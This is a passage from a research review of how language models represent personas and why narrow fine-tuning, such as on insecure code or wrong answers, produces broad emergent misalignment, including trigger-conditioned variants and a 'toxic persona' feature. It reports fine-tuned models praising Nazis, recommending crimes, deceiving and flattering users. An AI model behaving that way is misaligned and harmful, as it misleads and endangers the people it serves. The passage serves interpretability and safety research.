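Steering showed that the axis affects how far a model enters a role. The researchers picked 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, because the models tended to play these while still identifying as an AI. When Qwen was asked its name while playing a debugger, it said it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Steering too far produced strange responses, including one in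 which the debugger prayed to a god of code.

Steering towards the assistant had the opposite effect. Without steering, models assigned a harmful role gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, and steering reduced this considerably. Often the models still answered, but harmlessly. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist recommended vandalism without steering and a boycott with it. The assistant's values can influence how a model plays a harmful character, and steering let experimenters strengthen that influence.

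The axis seems to exist before post-training creates the assistant. When the base version of Gemma processed replies that the chat version had written in its various roles, its activations varied along nearly the same main directions. This evidence is limited because both versions were processing the same text. In a better test, the researchers took the axis from chat models, used it to steer the corresponding base models, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the base models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. Post-training therefore appears to have built the assistant partly out of helpful human characters that the model had already learned. If so, when a kindly doctor character resembles the assistant, some of the resemblance may come from the characters the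 assistant was built from rather than from the assistant leaking into the role.

### What moves a model along the axis

To study drift, the researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

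The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, which would make the movement less of a slow slide than the word "drift" suggests. However, the latest message can also reflect the earlier conversation, as when a question about a bug follows a long discussion of code, so the earlier turns may matter more than these figures suggest. Sending the same message at the end of different conversations would separate its effect from that of the earlier turns.

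A model playing a character can also drift back towards the assistant. In one conversation, a prompt had Qwen play an information broker who dealt in insider secrets. Questions about the broker's past kept it in the role, but requests for practical explanations moved it towards the assistant. By the end, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of its responses, though it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests. This may help explain why the characters that Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied faded faster when users asked for ordinary help, which is what the assistant usually provides.

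A character's distance from the assistant only roughly predicts how often it gives harmful answers. The researchers opened each conversation by giving Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request, using 2,750 openings and 440 requests. Across the models, position on the axis, which measures distance from the assistant, correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52 when measured after the opening, so it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers. The axis leaves out most of what a character is like.

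Once a model has stopped presenting itself as the assistant, its new persona may persist across turns because of the words of the conversation, or because of the keys and values that the network stores for every earlier token. Beckmann and Butlin tested this with a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to present itself as a conscious being. They left the text unchanged but shifted the stored keys and values for the model's own past turns along the Assistant Axis. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model said "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one said "language model" every time. A persona can therefore carry over through stored activations even when the text suggests a different character. The experiment was small and used one model and one conversation.

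In a second experiment on the same conversation, they kept the model's replies close to the assistant by limiting its activations. This barely changed the model's position on the axis while it read the user's messages. They suggest that the network uses the same direction to represent the user during those messages. If so, suppressing the axis while the model writes the user's message could change the user it portrays as well as remove the assistant, which would complicate the test with Bruno.

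### What a role shares with the assistant

A single axis can show that a character is far from the assistant, but not which of the assistant's habits it has kept. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for those habits individually with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

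activations ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction from the dictionary, and each *a* is how strongly that direction is active. At any one token, nearly every *a* is zero. A direction together with its strength is a *feature*. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as dogs or a childlike tone.

Danilov and colleagues applied this to Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model, using 42,500 samples in three settings. In 7,500, the default assistant replied to a user who expressed an emotion. In 30,000, the model replied as one of four characters: Jamy, a janitor at a CD shop; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; or a dog called Poppy. In the other 5,000, it wrote the start of a story in which a character felt an emotion. The researchers recorded the features at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I". They discarded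 features that were rare, about equally common in every setting, or dependent on the wording of the prompt, then steered the model with the rest to test their effects.

They counted a feature as present in a setting if its average strength there was at least half its highest average in any setting. By this measure, the assistant shared many features with the role-play characters and very few with the stories. The result was similar in Llama-3.1-8B:

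| Features shared | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: assistant and role-play | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Gemma: assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Llama: assistant and role-play | 45 | 27 | 34 |
| Llama: assistant and story | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Most of these shared features are not particularly assistant-like. But 15 of the features in Gemma, when turned up, made other speakers behave like the assistant or replaced them with the assistant. One, which made the speaker comfort the user, was active in at least 99.5% of the samples for the assistant and for each of the four characters. Another, which made the speaker describe itself as artificial, was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the character. With one exception, the features for the assistant's traits and nature were active in no more than about 2% of stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that the model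 builds a role-play character on a core of assistant features, which characters in written stories lack.

However, the comparison does not isolate the difference between playing a character and writing one. Poppy and the assistant often received exactly the same message from a user, such as one who was delighted that an airline would pay for a broken luggage handle. The stories contained no such user, so there was nobody for a comforting feature to respond to. Turning up most of the trait features didn't give story characters those traits, but that result has the same weakness, because a character who isn't talking to the user can't comfort them. A fairer test would have Jane answer the same remark from the same pupil in both a role-play and a story.

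Four characters are also too few to support a general claim about roles, and these four had only one-line descriptions, none of which ruled out being kind or helpful. A teacher who comforts someone may be acting in character, so an active comforting feature isn't necessarily a leak. The same feature would be much stronger evidence of a leak in a constable described as vindictive. The two models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, are far smaller than those most people use.

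The study offers a plausible account of what is added when a model enters a role. Two of Gemma's early features seem to separate writing as a character from describing one. When the researchers turned them down, an immersed character became something more like an assistant doing an impression. One of the two features was active in 4% of the assistant's replies, 45% of Jane's, and at least 97% of the other characters' replies and of the stories. When it was active in the assistant's replies, the assistant was mostly responding to strong emotion, and it was active in up to 23% of replies to users under stress. In a small follow-up with longer emotional conversations, Gemma's feature was active from the first reply, while a similar feature in Llama started at zero and reached the level seen in role-play by the fourth reply. Emotional conversations also cause drift along the Assistant Axis.

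Stories may keep the assistant's traits out, but they don't seem to protect secrets as well. Zhang's models leaked nearly as much when they wrote as the author of a scene.

### Who believes what, and who feels what

To keep a secret from one of its characters, a model has to represent who knows the secret as well as the secret itself. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how Llama-3-70B does this in very simple stories. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes is in her container.

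The network first marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It then copies the marks for Carla and her container to the word "coffee". To answer a question about a character and a container, the network finds the drink that carries both their marks and retrieves that drink's own mark, "second". It uses this mark to retrieve the word "coffee" only in later layers.

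The evidence comes from copying activations from another story into the original one. Beer is the first drink mentioned in the original story, while in the other story tea is both the first drink mentioned and the correct answer. When the researchers copied activations from the final token of the other story at layers 34 to 52, the model's answer to the original question changed to beer. Beer is wrong in both stories, so the copied activations must have carried an instruction to retrieve the first drink. Copying from layers after 56 changed the answer to tea, because by then the model had already retrieved the word. A model that merely associated Carla with coffee wouldn't produce this pattern.

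When a story says that one character can observe the other, the model also forms an internal marker for that relationship. When this marker was copied from a story in which Carla can see Bob into one in which she can't, the model's answer about Bob's drink changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

Llama therefore has a working mechanism for keeping beliefs apart. But the researchers used only stories about which the model had answered questions correctly, 80 per experiment, and asked it directly what a character believed. Most of the open-weight models in Zhang's study could also say who had understood a remark, yet still had the wrong character repeat it. A model may use the mechanism when it answers a question about a belief but not when it writes dialogue. Transplanting the marker in Zhang's scenes would test this. If changing "can't hear" to "can hear" inside the model did not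 change the character's reply, that would show that the reply did not depend on the marker.

Emotions seem to work differently. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They computed a vector for each emotion by averaging and subtracting, as for roles. They then compared the directions for both speakers' emotions during each speaker's turns, in dialogues where the two felt different things.

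The network had one set of directions for the feelings of whoever was speaking and another, almost at right angles to the first, for those of the other party. When the turn passed from user to assistant, the directions that had represented the user's feelings now represented the assistant's, and vice versa. The directions were much the same when two people with ordinary names replaced the user and the assistant.

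The researchers found no direction that tracks a character's mood throughout a conversation. When a text said that one friend was calm and another was not, the vector for calm became active again where the text next mentioned the calm friend. The network seems to look up a character's emotion when the emotion is relevant, much as it looks up what Carla believes.

This makes it important for the network to track whose turn it is. If it classified its partner's lines as its own, it could also attach the partner's feelings to the wrong speaker. Luo and Laban reduced echoing with clearer labels, which would fit this explanation, although they did not look at activations.

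### Do shared parts mean leakage?

The emotion vectors came from stories about fictional people, but they also affect the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, which on the usual Elo scale is enough to turn an even choice into a 77% preference. The assistant and a character in a story therefore share some of the internal representations that influence their behavior.

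When a model uses some of the same parts of its network for two characters, traits can leak between them, but they don't have to. If the characters used entirely separate parts, changing one set could not affect the other character. Shared parts make this kind of leakage possible, but they can still represent different levels of the same trait in each character.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and gave each task a score based on how often the model preferred it. They found the direction in the activations that best predicted the scores, using only the default assistant's choices. They then applied it to other personas, including an evil one whose preferences had a slight negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15).

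If the direction had represented only what the assistant likes, it should have predicted the evil persona's choices equally badly. Instead, its predictions correlated positively with those choices (0.24). When the assistant carried out tasks, harmful ones scored 4.5 points lower on this direction than harmless ones on the same subjects, but under the evil persona they scored 1.2 points higher. A comparison model that represented only the text rated the harmful tasks lower in both cases, so the reversal probably wasn't just a response to the words of the prompt.

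Steering confirmed that the characters used the direction. The researchers added the vector to one task in a pair and subtracted it from the other. Averaged over six personas, the chance of choosing the first task was about 95% when the vector was added to that task and about 5% when it was added to the second. In open-ended conversation, adding the vector made the evil persona more evil but had no such effect on the assistant. Strengthening the shared direction thus reinforced each character's own preferences, even when these were opposite, without passing them to other characters.

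However, a correlation of 0.24 means the direction explains only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences, so other parts of the network, shared or not, must account for most of it. Steering also did not have a comparable effect in the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and the direction did not transfer between that model's default assistant and a sadistic character created by fine-tuning. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may have room to represent their characters more separately.

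Which answers a model represents as true can also depend on the role it is playing. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They then gave the model an already written conversation in which an AI came to claim that it was conscious, as if Gemma had taken part. Answers to questions about the AI's own experience switched sides along this direction, so the claim of consciousness was now on the factual side. Answers about basic science barely moved. When two AIs argued over whether they were conscious, the model's representation began to swing back and forth after a few turns.

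The role changed how the network handled facts related to the role but had little effect on how it handled unrelated facts. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect than conversations. This difference, like the results of Danilov and colleagues, suggests that a model treats a character it is playing differently from one it is only writing about.

Finding the same feature in two characters is weak evidence of leakage, because a feature can be shared without making the characters alike. A direction for preference, for example, can take opposite values in different characters. A feature for comforting people is closer to a trait, so finding it active in a cruel character would be stronger evidence. Even then, one would need to turn the feature down and check whether the character became more faithful to its persona. If the character's behaviour didn't change, the feature may have been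 active without affecting it.

Interventions can answer such questions, but strong steering can give a direction an influence it doesn't normally have. Danilov and colleagues steered at twice each feature's peak strength. At comparable strengths, 40% to 72% of random directions, depending on the layer, also had some consistent effect on the text, though none brought out the assistant. Transplants like those of Prakash and colleagues are more convincing because they use activations the model produced itself, and because the researchers predicted a specific wrong answer in advance.

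None of these experiments changed one character and measured the effect on another in the same scene, but Beckmann and Butlin's method could be adapted to do this. An experimenter would keep the text of the inn scene the same, shift the stored activations for the thief's lines towards boldness, and see what the innkeeper does next. The innkeeper might grow more cautious, as people do around a bold thief. That would be legitimate influence if the network now represented the thief's words as more threatening. The trait would have leaked from the thief to the innkeeper if the innkeeper grew bolder for no reason in the story.

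## Narrow training that changes the assistant everywhere

Steering works only while an experimenter keeps adjusting the activations, but the effects of fine-tuning last and can spread far beyond the subject of the training examples. In emergent misalignment, a chat model fine-tuned to write faulty code may also start recommending crimes and praising dictators. Although the training data shows the default assistant misbehaving in one kind of task, its character changes in every kind of conversation.

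### The insecure code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a Python program and the assistant wrote code with a security hole, without warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

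A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, with malicious answers scoring lowest, and again for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the resulting rates as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected and 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance. According to *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, The Decoder's news report on the study by Betley and colleagues, the original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers, and training on only 500 different examples had little effect.

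Two control datasets helped to narrow down the cause:

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a program | Insecure code, no warning | Yes |
| Secure | Help with the same programs | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a course | The same insecure code | No |

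The effect therefore depended on training the model to write insecure code for someone who hadn't asked for it. Fine-tuning on programming or insecure code alone was not enough. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes another variant, in which the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Its broad misalignment also appeared only with the trigger.

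Later studies found the educational control less clear-cut. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same educational data and found almost no misalignment in its answers to ordinary questions. But when they wrapped the questions in text that presented them as teaching material, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. With the same wrapping, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, as did GPT-4o trained on the educational data (0.3%). In GPT-4.1, the educational framing seems to have confined the misalignment to conversations that resembled the training data. The contrast disappeared when Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. The insecure versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%.

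Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in any of these subjects made the model broadly misaligned, as bad code can, while correct answers to the same questions did not. When a user needed cash quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

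Wang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning. The reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded the wrong ones. A reward is a single number, so the model could not have picked up a malicious tone from another model's text.

### Bird names from 1838

Narrow training can also change the assistant's character without making it harmful. In the bird-name experiment mentioned earlier, from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and a different group of co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give an outdated name when asked for a bird species. The 208 names came from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) and are no longer used. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

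For example, Marks and colleagues mention that the model gave the number of US states as 38. That was correct from 1876 to 1889, but there were only 26 in 1838. The model had apparently inferred a rough period from the names rather than adopting the book's date.

The effect was much weaker in open models, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a way to strengthen it. In their training data, a user called Michael received 600 old bird names. With this data alone, Qwen3-8B adopted a nineteenth-century persona in only 8.1% of its replies to Michael's unrelated questions. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while the persona rarely appeared in replies to other users.

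Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the strength of the persona is

*a* × (1 if the user asks for a bird) + *b* × (1 if the user is Michael).

With only the old names, every training example has both features, so the data determine only that *a* + *b* should be about 1. Regularisation, which favours small changes, assigns most of this total to *a*, the bird request. Only *b* applies when Michael asks about history, so the effect there is small. Adding the modern names pushes *a* towards 0 and *b* towards 1, because those examples contain bird requests without the persona. A weak effect from narrow training may therefore mean that the model has tied its new character to the task. Adding harmless examples can then tie that character to something that occurs in many more conversations, such as a user's name.

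### The examples as evidence about the speaker

The persona selection model, in which each training example gives more weight to characters who would have given that reply, offers one explanation for both the insecure code and the bird names. The argument also needs three claims:

1. In human writing, traits go together, and a model that predicts such writing learns the connections. Someone who sabotages a stranger's program is more likely than most people to cheat in business, and someone who uses Audubon's names is more likely to live in his century.
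2. An unannounced security hole is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a competent and honest one.
3. The assistant draws on the same stock of characters in every conversation, so it also acquires the other traits of the characters that gained weight.

Written in terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change for an ideal reasoner. For each example, let *R* be the probability of the reply if the speaker is malicious, divided by its probability if the speaker is honest. If the examples are independent, then

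odds of malice afterwards = odds before × *R*₁ × *R*₂ × *R*₃ × …

Suppose the odds that the speaker is malicious start at one in a million, and a malicious speaker is twice as likely as an honest one to write each insecure reply. After 20 examples the odds have grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, so the speaker is as likely to be malicious as honest. If the user has asked for insecure code for a course, an honest assistant would write it too, so *R* is close to 1 and the odds hardly change.

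Real training has a much smaller effect than this calculation implies. Even if *R* were only 1.1, 500 independent examples would multiply the odds by about 5 × 10²⁰, yet 500 examples had little effect on GPT-4o. The examples may not be independent, since one cause could explain all of them, or fine-tuning may resemble Bayesian updating only loosely. Either way, the argument predicts which traits should grow stronger, but not by how much.

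The second claim is also open to question, because a careless programmer can write insecure code without malice. Wang and colleagues found some evidence on this by training some models on cartoonish errors, such as advice never to see a doctor, and others on subtle errors with convincing technical detail. The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment, as expected if they looked more like deliberate deception. Models trained on the cartoonish errors gave more satirical or absurd answers, as if the speaker had been joking. However, the judge counted satire as incoherent and left it out of the misalignment score, which could explain the small difference.

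Other traits spread in a similar way. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to answer as an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character in one subject. Each trait carried over to other subjects, such as health, careers and car maintenance, though sycophancy and hallucination spread more strongly than evil. This is less surprising than the insecure code result, because the training examples displayed the trait itself.

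### A toxic persona inside GPT-4o

If fine-tuning brings out an existing character, the model's activations should contain signs of it. Wang and colleagues looked for these signs with a sparse autoencoder that they had trained on activations from part of GPT-4o's pre-training data. They compared the model's activations on 44 questions that might elicit misalignment, before and after fine-tuning it on wrong answers. They then took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activations had grown most and steered the model with each.

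The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active when users tried to get around a model's safeguards by assigning it a persona. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and turning it down reduced the misalignment of fine-tuned models. Several other important features related to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

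The toxic persona feature became more active in every misaligned model, and the size of the increase was enough to distinguish all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, although that model gave no misaligned answers in the tests. After training with rewards for wrong answers, o3-mini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy persona".

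These results show that the feature can cause misaligned behaviour. They are weaker evidence that it explains why narrow training affects behaviour more broadly, because the researchers found the feature by looking for what had changed in models that were already misaligned.

### Removing the persona before training

Nadaf avoided this problem by identifying the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B processed the same reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the reply was identical, any difference in its activations had to come from the description. Nadaf used these differences to find a small *subspace*, a set of directions and all their combinations. Subspaces from four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, overlapped 657 times as much as random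 ones would.

To remove one direction from a model's activations, one subtracts the part that lies along it:

new activations = old activations − score × (direction with length 1).

In the earlier pirate vector example, a reply with activations (2, 3) scored 3.6 along the pirate direction, which is (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Subtracting 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activations leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which scores zero for piracy. Nadaf removed every direction in the subspace this way throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and in a separate test added the subspace to the original model.

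| Treatment of Qwen2.5-14B | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with a random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added | Up to 45.4%, rising with the strength |
| No fine-tuning, random vector added | 0% |

This result is the strongest evidence that emergent misalignment depends on something the model already had. The subspace overlapped with the direction for the default assistant, so removing the subspace might have worked by disrupting the assistant in general. But when Nadaf excluded the overlap from the subspace and repeated the removal, misalignment still fell to zero.

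However, the experiment does not isolate how a narrow lesson becomes a broad one. With the subspace removed, the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, and its score for giving that advice fell from 0.90 to 0. It may have lost the ability to play a reckless adviser on any subject, which would have left no narrow lesson to spread. Also, the random subspace had the same number of directions but probably carried less of the model's normal activity, so removing it would have disturbed the model less.

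Timing also mattered. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so either the finished model had other ways to express it or the late removal was less effective. Nadaf extracted the subspace from a chat model, so it could have come from post-training instead of the human writing in pre-training.

### Stories about villains versus answers to users

If a model learned its toxic persona from stories about villains, fine-tuning on such stories might bring it out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first confirmed that single features could control misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, turning up a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. They then searched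 a million web documents for those that activated such features most strongly, and found text about villains from fan sites, accounts of abuse and domination, and a lot of cynical political commentary.

For each of three features, the researchers built two training sets from the best-matching documents. One set presented the human-written text, with web clutter removed, as the assistant's reply to a suitable prompt. For the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer using each document as a starting point.

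The human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in Gemma 3 27B, and by then 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. When trained on the generated questions and answers, the same model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent ones 9.6% of the time. Questions and answers made from random documents led to misaligned answers only 4.0% of the time, so the villainous content did contribute.

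Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the role of assistant rather than teaching the model a new one. That would fit the persona explanation, since a harmful answer to a user is evidence about the assistant, while a story about a villain is mostly evidence about the villain. But this experiment also used the human-written documents as the assistant's replies, and they were such poor replies that the models often stopped answering sensibly.

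The change in the model's character could come from the question-and-answer form or from something about the wording of machine-written text. The bird names suggest the form matters, because they came straight from Audubon's book and still had this effect when used as answers. A better test would be to have people write harmful answers to the same questions.

### Other explanations

According to *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, harmful fine-tuning breaks the controls that post-training added, and the network reverts to its default behaviour. Wang and colleagues' experiments count against this. They used a version of GPT-4o with no training in refusing harmful requests. It had fewer controls to lose, but fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The results with bird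 names are also hard to explain this way, because answering as if in the nineteenth century is not a plausible default behaviour.

Another possibility is that some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. Nadaf found some support for this by measuring how the first step of fine-tuning would change the probability of misaligned answers compared with aligned ones. Most of this early change had nothing to do with the speaker's intentions. Insecure code made misaligned answers relatively more likely than the educational version did, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared, and ordinary, harmless chat data had a slightly larger effect than insecure code.

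A broad change may also be easier to learn than a narrow one. A network that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn both the bad advice and when to give it, while one that gives bad advice everywhere only has to learn the advice. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue for a version of this. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises their case, the broad solution is more stable, fits the training data better and has more influence on the prediction of ordinary text. This is compatible with the persona explanation, because an existing malicious character could be what makes the broad solution easy to learn.

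Researchers disagree about whether different kinds of harmful training cause the same internal change. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three of the five most important attention heads were in the same places in every fine-tuned model. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction for misalignment depended on the form of the training data. In OLMo 3.1, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model that had learned bad medical advice made its misalignment worse.

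Li and colleagues think the persona explanation is wrong. They measured how far the original model's activations on each of 822 test prompts were from its average activations on the training prompts. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they prompted a model to play an evil persona, the harmfulness of its answers did not fall with distance in this way, so they conclude that fine-tuning does not switch the model to an evil character.

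The correlation is good evidence against a complete switch, in which every conversation would change equally. It doesn't rule out a persona that is more likely to appear in some contexts than others, like the one that greeted Michael. An instruction to be evil applies to the whole conversation, so there is no reason for its effect to fade with distance from a training set. The correlation of −0.73 may overstate how well distance predicts a single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer with the best result.

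### Training a model to say what it does not believe

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, propose that models become misaligned when training makes them assert things they represent as false. They had Qwen3.6-27B write wrong solutions to mathematics problems and then rewrite them to be more wrong. They sorted the results by how wrong they were into five training sets, none of which contained anything harmful. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time after training on the least wrong set, and more than 60% of the time after training on the most wrong set, which caused little loss of general ability. Trivia, cooking and sport showed the same trend.

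The fine-tuned models stated wrong answers when they wrote freely, but in multiple-choice questions they still gave the true answer a higher probability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. To test this, they trained the model to accept a false version of each of 12 recent events, using two training sets. For the first set, the model that wrote the answers was told to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the second, it was given a coherent story in which the false version was true. Training on the story-based answers changed the model's beliefs more deeply and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

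This can be compatible with the persona explanation. An honest character says what seems true, so a false answer is evidence of dishonesty only if the model treats it as false. The lower the probability the model assigns to an answer being true, the stronger the evidence that the character giving it is dishonest. Of the eight traits the researchers tracked, dishonesty was among the three that grew most in the models trained on wrong answers.

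They also projected the training data onto persona vectors before training, but this did not predict which version of a false event would cause more misalignment. Persona vectors therefore failed as a warning system. The result is weaker evidence against the persona explanation, because the test covered only eight traits and did not include the model's beliefs after training.

The two explanations make different predictions about a quiz game in which the user asks for wrong answers. In such a game, the model says things it doesn't believe, but its character isn't being dishonest. Dubiński and colleagues tested a similar case by training GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers, with a system prompt that requested them. Without that prompt, the trained model passed the standard tests, which fits the persona explanation. With the prompt, 12% to 22% of its answers were misaligned, depending on which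 model had written the training data. The persona explanation fits this result less well, because the request should have provided an innocent reason for the wrong answers.

### What a misalignment rate leaves out

Most of these comparisons use the percentage of answers that a judge model scores below some threshold, so the results depend on the judge and the threshold as well as the model being tested. Nadaf's judge gave only about ten different alignment scores, so the percentage below 30 mostly measured how often it gave one particular score. Li and colleagues' judge agreed only moderately with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.60).

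Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to measure the effect more carefully. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items and scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hallucination. It leaves out items on the subject of the training data, uses two judge models from different developers and compares each fine-tuned model with the original. The change in each behaviour is

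shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is the share of the possible increase that actually happened. If a model was deceptive in 60% of answers before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards, the shift is 0.17 / 0.40 = 0.425.

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each. The usual eight questions gave a reasonable estimate of the overall change (a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift), but they missed many changes in specific behaviours. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics answers also produced none but shifted deception by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

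Wang and colleagues had already noticed that the kind of bad behaviour depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and invading privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. A single toxic persona would likely produce much the same mixture of bad behaviour each time. If fine-tuning does bring out existing characters, different datasets probably bring out different ones, or different mixtures of their traits.

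Lost ability can also be mistaken for bad character. For example, a model that no longer knows an answer may be scored as hallucinating. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift in the study, 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much, 5.9 points, but its shift was only 0.217, so lost ability can't fully explain the shifts. In Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 27 percentage points, and the misalignment scores cover only the coherent answers.

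A model that seems immune may just have had gentler training. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any dataset, with an average shift of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method, which trains small additions to selected parts of the network, reached too little of this model's unusual architecture. They also trained each model only once on each dataset. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues got Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model from the same family, above 60% by using different data and a learning rate five times as high.

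## Whether harmful training also blurs the characters together

Most explanations of emergent misalignment concern one character, the default assistant. But the other characters depend on the same weights, and harmful fine-tuning could have two effects, possibly at once. It could replace the assistant with a darker character, which alone would leave the other characters intact. It could also damage the model's ability to tell characters apart, making a constable and an innkeeper less distinct even in a story unrelated to the training data. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, call the first effect "assistant-persona reweighting" and the second "persona-model collapse".

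*The Chameleon's Limit* uses a similar term, "persona collapse", for the lack of variety among simulated people in ordinary models, while Costa and Vicente use theirs for a change that harmful fine-tuning causes.

### A hundred characters before and after

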